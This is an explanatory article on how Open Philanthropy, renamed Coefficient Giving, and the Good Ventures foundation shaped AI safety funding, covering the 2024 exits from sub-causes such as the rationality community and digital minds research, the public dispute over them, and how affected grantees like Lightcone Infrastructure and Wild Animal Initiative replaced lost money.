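# How Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, and what that did to the concentration of AI safety funding (2024–2025)

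## How one couple's money came to fund much of AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, either through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Outside the AI companies, much of this work happens at universities, nonprofits and think tanks, which depend on grants. The largest philanthropic source of those grants has long been a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, an organization they co-founded that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

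In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, Tuna described what the AI safety grants pay for. Some fund evidence of what the most capable systems can do, such as tests of their skill at cyberattacks or biological research. Others support safeguards, including methods of detecting misbehavior in AI systems and policy work at think tanks. Still others train people for careers in the field.

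### The couple, the foundation and the adviser

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and Tuna had been a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, according to Carbonara's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (2025), a profile in Time. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. Tuna was 25, the youngest person ever to sign, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). In 2014 The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* cited a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz was worth $8.1 billion. Fortune's November 2025 headline put the couple's wealth at $20 billion.

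The couple launched Good Ventures in 2011, and Tuna spent about a year asking philanthropists, nonprofits and advisers how to give the money away. Most told them to follow their passions, which Tuna didn't find very helpful. She had more in common with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007 to tell ordinary donors where a dollar does the most good. She joined its board in April 2011. The next year, Karnofsky (2012) announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organizations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They shared a list of priorities, divided the research between them and sometimes interviewed the same job candidates. But they remained separate organizations, each with full authority over its own money and none over the other's, and that rule was to settle any disagreement they could not resolve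 by consensus.

The joint work began as GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to any cause. In 2014 the partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project, partly because they wanted a name that belonged to neither of them (Open Philanthropy, 2014). It served a few very large donors, while GiveWell served many small ones, and it took on causes with weaker evidence and larger possible benefits. By 2016 most staff worked on only one of the two projects. They separated on 1 June 2017, when GiveWell sold the project's assets and transferred its staff to a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, gave reputation as one reason, since Open Philanthropy's more debatable bets could hurt GiveWell's reputation for caution. He also explained that a company's staff, unlike a charity's, could freely recommend investments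 and even political contributions, though choosing a company meant giving up a tax deduction on running costs.

Several legal entities grew up around this arrangement. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* describes them as they stood in 2025, shortly before the renaming.

| Entity | Role |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures | The couple's foundation, which made grants but had no employees |
| Open Philanthropy LLC | Employed the staff who investigated and recommended most grants |
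| Open Philanthropy 501(c)(3) | A tax-exempt nonprofit that employed most research staff and made some grants itself |
| Donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Received most grant recommendations; its money came mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | A social welfare organization, a type of nonprofit that US law allows to lobby more freely |

### The path of a grant

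A university lab that wanted money from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research in 2023 would usually have started with a conversation rather than a standard application. According to Open Philanthropy's website, the applicant first spoke for an hour with an investigator, often the program officer in charge of the cause. Over the next one to three months, the investigator examined the plan, the budget and the likely obstacles, which took two to ten hours of the applicant's time. If the case looked strong, the investigator wrote it up for senior leadership, who discussed it and decided within a week or two whether to give "conditional approval".

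No money had moved by this point, and Open Philanthropy could not legally promise any. Its grants team collected the paperwork and sent a formal recommendation to an outside funder. This was usually the donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose donors may advise on grants while the charity keeps legal control. In other cases it was Good Ventures. The funder did legal checks, approved the grant and paid it. In 2023 the median time from the start of this formal stage to payment was 52 days for universities and 25 days for other US nonprofits. The investigator then asked for progress reports, often every six months, and a request for renewal led to another investigation.

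The funders made over 99.5 percent of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, and most of the exceptions were cancelled at the grantee's request. The couple's influence came mainly before a grant was formally recommended. According to an early Open Philanthropy account of its grantmaking, every grant in the first years needed the approval of both Tuna and Karnofsky. By March 2017 the two had loosened this into a "50/40/10 rule". For at least half of a program officer's grantmaking, they had to understand and agree with the case. For up to another 40 percent, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the remaining 10 percent with only basic checks. Program officers thus had a good deal of freedom, but most of their grantmaking still had to be something that Tuna, one of the two donors, could at least imagine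 supporting.

### A separate organization with one main donor

Good Ventures relied on Open Philanthropy almost completely for advice. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, including $155 million for charities and projects that GiveWell had identified. It gave only about $4 million in other areas of its own interest. Good Ventures could in principle have hired staff or found another adviser, but Open Philanthropy had no comparable substitute for the couple's money, which had also paid for its staff. When Open Philanthropy left GiveWell, Good Ventures covered the previous eight months of its operating costs, about $2.45 million.

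Tuna and Moskovitz held two of the five seats on the company's board and two of the five on the nonprofit's board, which Moskovitz chaired. The other members could outvote them, but only on Open Philanthropy's affairs, not on how the couple used their fortune. The rule of 2012 still described the relationship. Staff could reach their own view about which AI safety projects deserved money, but if the donors disagreed, the staff had little other money to spend.

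Open Philanthropy meant to advise other donors eventually. Coefficient Giving (2025) gives this as the reason the organization stayed separate from Good Ventures. But the couple's own giving plans came first and kept the staff busy for more than a decade.

### What spending down required

Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes and leave no endowment. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) translated this into a yearly budget of 5 percent of the available capital. US private foundations must pay out at least that share, and 5 percent was also a reasonable guess at the return on the couple's investments after inflation, so giving at that rate would keep the fortune at about the same size. The staff chose it as a starting point while they learned the work, and expected the percentage to rise until the organization reached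 its peak level of giving.

A simple calculation shows how far annual giving had to rise. If a fortune earns 5 percent a year after inflation, a donor who wants to spend it all in T years through equal annual payments must give away a fraction 0.05 / (1 − 1.05^−T) of the starting sum each year. For a $20 billion fortune, that is about 6.5 percent, or roughly $1.3 billion a year, over 30 years, and about 8 percent, or roughly $1.6 billion a year, over 20. A rise in the value of the investments increases these amounts.

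Giving started far below this. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, kept the 5 percent budget and expected the staff to finish investigating over $100 million in grants that year, up from less than $20 million the year before but still well short of the budget. Giving was limited by the supply of good grants and the staff time to find them, so a second billionaire would have added money that the staff could not yet spend well. Tuna did not say that the couple were approaching a spend-down rate until her 2026 interview, by which time they had given more than $5 billion.

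### Why few other large donors appeared

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field barely existed. One early grant went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for what Open Philanthropy called the first dedicated round of academic grants in the area. In his 2016 post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 percent. He could imagine useful grants eventually totaling billions of dollars, but had not yet seen many. Tuna recalls that the risks seemed speculative to most people then, and that she did not fully feel the urgency herself. She funded the work because she trusted colleagues who did, and wealthy people without such colleagues had much less reason to start.

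Coefficient Giving says that three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires have given away less than 5 percent of their wealth, and that donors often blame a lack of confidence in their ability to find outstanding opportunities. Coefficient Giving advises such donors, so it has an interest in that explanation, though Tuna's experience in 2011 fits it.

A dominant funder can also discourage other donors. GiveWell's 2015 post discussed this problem for its recommended charities. If Good Ventures waited to see what other people gave and then filled the remaining gap, each dollar from anyone else would only save Good Ventures a dollar, and a donor who understood this would stop giving. GiveWell's staff decided that Good Ventures would cover all of the most valuable needs and, as a rough guide, half of the other good ones, for a total of about $44.4 million that year. They added that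 the problem mattered less for causes with no other logical supporters. AI safety had almost none in 2015. There was therefore less reason to limit Good Ventures' giving to protect other donors' incentives in AI safety than in global health, and Good Ventures could become the main funder before anyone had built up a second group of donors.

### The rise and collapse of the FTX funders

In 2022 a second large source of money appeared, the FTX Future Fund. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a supporter of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many AI safety funders have ties to that movement. The fund opened in February and planned to give at least $100 million and perhaps as much as $1 billion in its first year, according to Fortune (2022). By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth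 about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, concerned AI. It also gave more than a hundred people outside its staff their own budgets to distribute, so for a few months researchers had many more people to ask for funding.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and recipients of money from Bankman-Fried's circle stopped getting promised payments. The news organization ProPublica, for example, had received only the first part of a $5 million grant. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days it paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community while it worked out how far to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would still make a grant. More projects were now competing for its money, which falling markets had already reduced. It invited Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse to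 apply, but *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* said they would have to meet the same standard as everyone else. Smaller funders also became more selective. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants in AI safety, estimated that its new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of a plurality of funders. He said he had never thought two were enough, but he had seen "momentum", and after FTX collapsed he no longer expected more donors to follow.

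### Who caused the dependence

Open Philanthropy announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation would stop funding some areas. The post called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". In a comment in June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, replied that Open Philanthropy was itself largely responsible for that reliance. He wrote that he had worked for years on two projects meant to widen the donor base, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and repeatedly discouraged him from pursuing them. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps distribute the donations of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other, Lightspeed Grants, was intended to let more donors give through the same kind of process.

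Another commenter doubted that this was a failure. Tallinn already wanted to make large donations, the commenter argued, so it was natural for him to pay for the machinery, and this made him a donor independent of Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy had paid instead, it would have had one more channel for its own money, which it could close at any time.

Habryka partly agreed, writing that it was not a crazy decision to think Tallinn better placed to pay. But he had asked only for development and operating costs, not money to pass on to others, and Lightspeed was meant to attract donors beyond Tallinn. By his account, Open Philanthropy took six months to answer his last request, made around April 2023, and then turned down everything except LessWrong without asking what the rest would cost. The wider discouragement is harder to establish because his evidence came mostly from casual conversations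 with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

Moskovitz shared Habryka's goal of a broader funding base and thought that having Good Ventures as sole funder stood in the way. He was sorry that Open Philanthropy "may have" dissuaded Habryka. He wrote of the time and energy recently lost, "I regret that and accept a good deal of responsibility". These comments do not confirm that the staff had worked against other donors.

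Other evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy was not generally hostile to other funders. In 2023 the head of EA Funds, the group of grantmaking funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, reported in *EA Funds organisational update* that Open Philanthropy's staff had themselves proposed steps to make EA Funds visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. To ease the change, it offered two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. But the offer came only after FTX had failed, and in the same year that Habryka says Open Philanthropy turned Lightspeed down.

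## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024, and why

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that it would exit "a handful of sub-causes", or parts of larger programs. Together these accounted for less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole program, and it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in existing areas. But "by default" it would no longer expand into new causes in the near term.

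Good Ventures had already notified the grantees immediately affected, and it apologized to them. It wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, shared the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June and apologized for his organization's part in the surprise. He added that staff would apply a higher bar to grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited time and attention. The change therefore affected programs that had lost no sub-cause. A program officer who wanted to recommend an unusual AI safety project now had to consider how much of the couple's attention it might take up, as well as how much good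 it might do.

### How much money was involved

Good Ventures did not say which year's grantmaking it had used for the 5 percent. It gave $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023, and 5 percent of that is about $29 million. In a job advertisement, *Director of Partnerships*, Open Philanthropy put the couple's commitments for the same year at just under $800 million, 5 percent of which is almost $40 million.

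Coefficient Giving reports that it recommended $650 million in 2024, and 5 percent of that is $32.5 million. The $650 million probably includes some money from other donors. Open Philanthropy reported in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* that funders beyond Good Ventures accounted for about 15 percent of what it raised or directed that year. If the same share applies to the $650 million, Good Ventures' part was about $550 million, and 5 percent of that is about $28 million.

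The exits ended at most $28 million to $40 million a year in grants, depending on which annual total the 5 percent is applied to. For comparison, Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. But the 5 percent covered every cause that Good Ventures supported, including animal welfare, and the foundation did not publish a breakdown, so AI safety's share of the loss may have been much smaller.

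A small percentage of a large funder's budget can be most of a small field's income. Suppose a program spends $100 million a year, including $5 million on one sub-cause that gets another $1 million from other donors. Ending the program's grants to that sub-cause would cut the program's spending by 5 percent and the sub-cause's funding by more than 80 percent. The percentages also covered only existing grants, so if Good Ventures declined to enter a new area, the loss counted as zero, however much Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to spend there.

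### Which areas lost support

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes or organizations they had stopped supporting, as the opening post of a 2024 forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, pointed out. Several commenters on Berger's post had asked for one, because other donors could not fill the gaps without knowing what they were. Moskovitz answered many of these comments himself but refused to explain specific decisions. He expected people to use further detail as "additional attack surface area", and he preferred to be "less legible". The public information therefore comes from grantees, people close to them, and remarks by Berger and Moskovitz.

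The cuts to animal welfare work are the best documented. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, said in a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* that Good Ventures had decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Funding in those areas had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including publications on the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects. A commenter under Berger's post had already named the same two areas in June, and said the exit covered all invertebrates and all work on wild animals, even where humans cause the harm. Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work that had not convinced him. Another commenter wrote that the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same and that the money would go to other strategies within the program.

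Good Ventures also stopped funding the rationality community, the network around the forum LessWrong and related organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka wrote that he had received an email about the change, and that Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer make grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, although Lightcone works on AI safety. Moskovitz confirmed the general point: "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore". Neither said exactly which organizations counted as part of the community, and many AI safety researchers have some connection to LessWrong.

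Digital minds is a different case, because Good Ventures had never made it a focus area. The term covers research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Berger gave it as an example of a new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Rethink Priorities believed it had also lost significant funding for this research, but the person who wrote the reply called the estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities may have lost money it expected to receive, or a grant from another program.

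The evidence on right-of-center AI policy is later and indirect. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was "now open to considering a wider range" of recommendations there, which implies that it had considered a narrower range before. He said the same of macrostrategy, the study of large questions that affect humanity's long-term future. His wording does not establish whether Good Ventures had ended existing grants in these fields or only declined new ones. The commenter who listed the animal areas also named gene editing, but knew little about exits outside animal welfare and could not say whether this one covered human uses, such as work against malaria.

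| Area | What Good Ventures did | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed invertebrates | Exited | High |
| Wild animals | Exited | High |
| Rationality community | Exited | High, though its boundaries are unclear |
| Digital minds | Declined to enter as a focus area | High; the loss of earlier grants is uncertain |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Accepted only a narrower range of grants | Moderate |
| Macrostrategy | Accepted only a narrower range of grants | Moderate |
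| Gene editing | Possibly exited | Low |

### Attention and conviction

Good Ventures attributed the exits mainly to its leaders' lack of time. It had added many focus areas and strategies in a couple of years without planning adequately for the time and energy each would take from its leaders. It now wanted a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders felt "more bought in" on.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024*, its staff had more than doubled in two years to about 110, its annual giving had nearly doubled to more than $750 million, and it had added five program areas. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore had more programs to follow, and they were also following them more closely. Tuna had become more involved again, and some months before the exits, Berger wrote that the couple would now have input on certain decisions that staff would recently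 have made alone.

A shortage of money does not explain the cuts well. Good Ventures expected its total giving to rise, and in early 2025 Open Philanthropy was still considering whether to advise it to spend significantly faster on risks from AI. Open Philanthropy thought in retrospect that it had increased spending on technical AI safety too slowly, because it had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had been disappointed by earlier results. Moskovitz wrote that the couple's capital had come to feel almost infinite, and that they had mistakenly assumed everything else they needed was infinite too. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as "more finite than capital".

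One commenter doubted that "limited capacity" could explain which areas Good Ventures stopped funding, and asked why research on digital minds would take up more of the couple's attention than a grant for technical AI safety. The commenter suspected that the phrase was a polite way of saying that the donors did not believe in some of the work. Habryka similarly guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz did not consider the areas valuable, and that Open Philanthropy did not have time to persuade them.

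Moskovitz replied that he generally believed all the areas were valuable in expectation (on average across their possible outcomes), but he would accept more trouble for the ones he had more conviction about. National political work made him anxious about retribution, and he accepted that because he believed in the work. Insect welfare was harder to justify to himself, since he could be thinking about chickens, cows or pigs instead, and after long consideration he remained unconvinced. It did not cost much, he wrote, but the amount kept growing, and there were more and more small areas like it. He would rather have handed it to a donor who felt strongly about it.

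Moskovitz's examples answer the commenter's question fairly well. A cause can take up a donor's attention because its grants are complicated, but also because the donor doubts it and must keep defending it anyway. The amount of money makes little difference, so a $1 million grant in a field he doubted could take more of his attention than a $20 million grant in a field he trusted. He wrote that he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

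Later events also suggest that Good Ventures' leaders, despite the limit on their attention, could still make room for a new cause when they were convinced of it. In 2024, Open Philanthropy began searching for someone to lead a new program on economic growth in poorer countries, with at least $30 million to direct over three years. It had been interested in the subject since before its launch, and early results from exploratory grants had encouraged it. An outside donor agreed to help expand the program, so the inference about Good Ventures depends on its having supplied much of the rest of the money.

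### Responsibility and reputation

Reputation became the most disputed explanation. Habryka had suggested that the couple wanted to avoid work that might damage their public standing, or "weird" work that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz first called this basically right, but added that he thought such work also hurt the whole effective altruism movement. Research on digital minds, for example, could lead people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the Terminator films. Most of the catastrophes that AI safety researchers worry about do not require conscious machines.

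He later withdrew his agreement because readers had taken it to mean that public relations was the only reason. He wrote that he had understood Habryka's guess to include other drawbacks and had tried several times to describe them. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him.

Good Ventures' choice of which areas to drop supports him to some extent. Another commenter observed that most of the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year had concerned FTX, billionaire philanthropy and the risk of human extinction from AI. Yet Good Ventures kept funding work on AI risk and dropped research on wild animals and invertebrates, which had drawn little hostile coverage. A foundation that cared only about its image would probably have chosen differently. But a donor can also worry about future bad publicity. Someone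 else in the discussion reported that even highly educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems. Moskovitz expected plenty of criticism to continue and thought that having fewer controversial grants would at least reduce it.

His remarks about responsibility went further than those about image. He wrote that he wanted agency over the couple's grants and was tired of finding out that he had paid for the platform of someone he loathed, which would bother a donor even without press coverage. He also accepted that the exits might do harm on balance. He wrote that, after much introspection, he preferred to forgo potential value, even though supporting the rationality community seemed to have positive expected value.

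This is an unusual position for a supporter of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy would normally fund a grant with a high enough expected value, whatever the donor felt about the recipient, but Moskovitz was adding a separate condition. Other commenters attributed this to a belief that people are responsible for the consequences of what they fund, so it is better to do fewer things well than more things badly. Moskovitz replied that endorsement was part of his reasoning, but his limited energy was a larger part.

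Several people asked whether Moskovitz could avoid the problem by distancing himself further from the grants. One proposal was for Good Ventures to give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, which could then support unpopular work without consulting the couple. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the distinction. He gave an example from San Francisco. In 2019 the couple made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Many people thought the couple supported Boudin and disliked them for it, though Moskovitz had not even voted for him. The couple published a statement to clarify this, but it helped only a little.

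Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect the couple's reputation, but he still favored one because it would have created another independent funder. Moskovitz left open returning to the idea in some years if a real plurality of funders proved impossible. For the time being, he had a reason to keep control of the money because he felt responsible for it, although he also wanted the field to depend on him less.

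Moskovitz hoped that other donors would share the work of choosing and defending grants as well as the cost. One commenter questioned whether this would protect AI safety's reputation, arguing that new funders might take less care than Good Ventures over how their grants looked and that journalists would still associate those grants with the same movement. Moskovitz replied that spreading risky work across several funders sometimes reduced some of its risks. His experience with FTX had been discouraging, because the existence of a second large foundation had not protected him. Outsiders regarded him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

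### The dispute over a blacklist

Habryka accepted that donors could choose their own priorities, but he complained that Good Ventures had misdescribed what it was doing. A foundation cutting priorities might, for example, drop biosecurity and keep AI safety. By Habryka's account, Good Ventures had kept AI safety but was excluding people within it because of their methods, associations or conclusions. He called this a blacklist. He based this description on the email he had received and on what he had heard from others, and admitted that he knew very little about the policy.

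He thought the policy would make research worse. The people he knew who studied digital minds did so because they thought it was one of the best ways to improve the outcome of AI development, and their findings might affect technical decisions about how to control AI systems. He argued that a funder could demand consistent reasoning, accurate predictions and a good record, but should not decide in advance which conclusions researchers may reach. He also believed that open inquiry into strange questions had helped attract Tallinn and other wealthy donors to the field, so cutting it might leave AI safety with fewer funders in the long run.

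Moskovitz thought the opposite. He had seen the movement become steadily less appealing to other funders, and he believed its tolerance for fringe opinions was part of the reason. He objected especially to "decoupling", the practice of judging an idea apart from its social consequences and the reputation of the person who holds it. He thought this had become a kind of purity test, in which the community welcomed people with extreme opinions as long as they held at least one unpopular but true view. Habryka called this a poor description of the community. He wrote that its members would not dismiss someone's work on one topic because of an offensive opinion on another, but were very selective about whom they respected. Neither man offered data on how potential donors had reacted.

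They came closer to agreement on how the policy worked. Habryka asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge whether each organization reduced the risk from AI, or to judge it himself if he had the time. Moskovitz answered that time was "precisely the problem". He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust it by default. The couple had first tried to remove individual problem cases, but he could not predict well enough how a grant would turn out from his impressions when it was made. He also said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. Broad rules were the practical alternative, though they would also exclude some good projects.

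Habryka found this summary reasonable. He still thought the announcement should have made the policy's nature clearer, but said he would not call it lying. The word "blacklist" describes the treatment of the rationality community fairly well, since Good Ventures excluded a group of people whose work partly fell within a cause it still supported. It fits the animal exits less well, because those were based on the subject of the research. A team that studied insects could presumably still apply for money to study chickens.

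The dispute also showed that Open Philanthropy's staff had less freedom than before. A commenter asked Berger whether the organization could still do what it thought most effective. He replied that the answer was complicated because individual staff had always needed approval from others, but he confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy in weighing the costs and benefits of the exits. Habryka predicted that staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but considered it a matter of judgment whether the change was also "huge", as Habryka had put it.

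An anonymous commenter, citing conversations with people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders, suspected that some of those leaders, as well as the donors, wanted to drop the areas. The commenter had also heard that staff were told to stop the work rather than look for another donor to fund it. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was already willing to support such areas with a new funder's money and planned to do much more to find one. The anonymous account is secondhand and conflicts with both organizations' public statements.

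### What reopened in October 2025

On 1 October 2025, less than two months before Open Philanthropy changed its name, Berger announced that Good Ventures was now willing to support work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. The staff had not yet decided which program should handle it or whether to invite applications publicly. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of grants in right-of-center AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, including macrostrategy, but would judge these case by case for now. Berger hoped to publish clearer guidance later. He did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community.

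He gave no reason for the change. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz had written that he was not arguing against research on digital minds, that he considered such minds worthy of moral concern, and that he hoped another funder would pay for the work. He had felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety". More time, more conviction, or a shift in how the public saw the subject could have changed the answer. Case-by-case review partly restores, at least for a few small fields, the kind of judgment he had found unworkable in 2024.

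Berger thought the update mattered little in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and could direct promising projects to them. He asked researchers to keep sending proposals whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

By 2026 Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate" its giving, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger's letter also set the goal of growing without losing the organization's willingness to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. The largest increase went to the global health programs that GiveWell recommends, a cause Good Ventures had supported from the beginning. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their 2026 commitment to these programs from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase more than 20 times the highest estimate of the annual savings from the 2024 exits.

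## Which organizations lost funding, and what replaced it

The exits were small for Good Ventures, but some grantees had depended on this money for most of their income. If an organization spends $1 million a year and loses a donor who gave $800,000 of it, the other donors must increase their giving fivefold, from $200,000 to $1 million, to maintain its budget. In general, an organization that loses a share s of its income must multiply the rest by 1 / (1 − s) to replace it, which means doubling it after a 50 percent loss and raising ten times as much after a 90 percent loss.

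In December 2024, Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that even organizations Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80 percent of their money from it. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies equipment for stunning shrimp before slaughter, said that 80 to 90 percent of its funding came from Open Philanthropy.

Savings can delay the problem. If the organization in the example has $400,000 in savings and keeps spending $1 million a year, the savings will cover the shortfall for six months. If it immediately cuts its budget by 40 percent, the savings will last a year. A grantee that learns early that a funder is leaving therefore has a reason to shrink before the money stops, even if it hopes to find another donor.

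Finding a new donor also costs money, and few grantees had any set aside for it. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's June 2024 announcement pointed out that a $200,000 grant in effective altruism usually pays for about $200,000 of work. Sales and marketing may make up 20 to 60 percent of a fast-growing business's costs, but these nonprofits had to look for new donors in whatever time their staff could spare.

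### Lightcone Infrastructure

Open Philanthropy had already reduced its support for Lightcone before Good Ventures announced the exits. Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* lists an early pair of grants totaling $4.5 million over two years for LessWrong and Lightcone's offices, among other projects. *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) lists a later pair totaling $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong and early work on new projects, and the remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. An exit grant is a final payment to help a grantee adjust.

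Open Philanthropy then stopped funding LessWrong too, as part of its exit from the rationality community. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's November 2024 fundraising post, Habryka wrote that the rule excluded projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even if there was a strong case for the rest of their work. Some Open Philanthropy staff still thought highly of LessWrong. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants, later wrote that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had greatly helped bring people and knowledge into AI safety.

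Besides Good Ventures, Lightcone had also lost the FTX Future Fund as a funder, and after FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sued to recover the money Lightcone had received. Lightcone returned about half of it and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. Tallinn and an associated organization provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn would therefore pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million, which would take about $2.6 million in recommendations. About half of the fund's recommenders also had to abstain from decisions on Lightcone, mostly because they were friends with its staff.

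Habryka estimated, "extremely roughly", that only a sixth of Lightcone's 2022 funding was still available. But Lightcone had shrunk from about $8 million a year to about $3 million mainly during 2023, so the exit announced in June 2024 cannot explain most of that decline. The exit mainly closed off the largest remaining source of money.

In November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed about $3 million for the next 12 months. This was more than the roughly $2 million in donations it expected to need in a normal year, because two interest payments on Lighthaven's mortgage fell in the same 12 months. The interest is $1 million a year, and Lightcone had postponed its November payment until March.

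Individual donors filled the gap. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb had each given $1 million in 2023, and another donor opened the new fundraiser with $150,000. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that donations had almost exactly matched its net spending of $3.1 million for the year. Lighthaven's revenue also rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to about $3.2 million in 2025, though the venue still cost $400,000 more than it earned. Tallinn's contribution is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026), an entry in an online database, lists a $513,500 grant from him in 2024, but an automated check confirmed only the amount, not the recipient.

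Some donors doubted that Lightcone could use much more money. One who gave $3,000 thought that funding beyond the roughly $3 million needed to avoid serious cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Another reader asked why staff had not halved their salaries, which came to $1.4 million for six people. These are reasonable concerns, and an organization that relies on hundreds of small donors has to address them every year.

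Lightcone survived, but without the security of a two-year grant. It needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to shut it down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million in donations, up to $325,000. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations through one online platform, just above the shutdown threshold. That year Lightcone also introduced *Lightcone Commons*, a system for distributing other people's donations.

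### Wild Animal Initiative and the Navigation Fund

Wild Animal Initiative, which conducts and funds research on wild animal welfare, got about $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly half of its budget. After the exit, the group reported that Open Philanthropy would pay out the rest of a three-year, $6 million grant that ran until 30 June 2026, but would give nothing after that. Wild Animal Initiative therefore had two years to double its other income, which had fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023.

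Wild Animal Initiative did not expect to double its income in time. It projected that it could avoid layoffs if its income grew 12 percent a year for five years, to about 1.76 times its starting level, and if it made major cuts to its grants to outside scientists. Its immediate goal was to raise $240,000 by the end of 2024 from people who gave $10,000 or less. This was about an eighth of what Open Philanthropy had been giving each year, so small donors could not replace the lost money by themselves. But the organization wanted more of them so that it would not depend on a single funder again.

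A few months later another large funder stepped in, McCaleb's Navigation Fund, which had opened the year before. Wild Animal Initiative's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* described a non-binding commitment by the fund to support, through 2026, all the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare program could no longer support. The Shrimp Welfare Project and Rethink Priorities confirmed in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* that the commitment included them.

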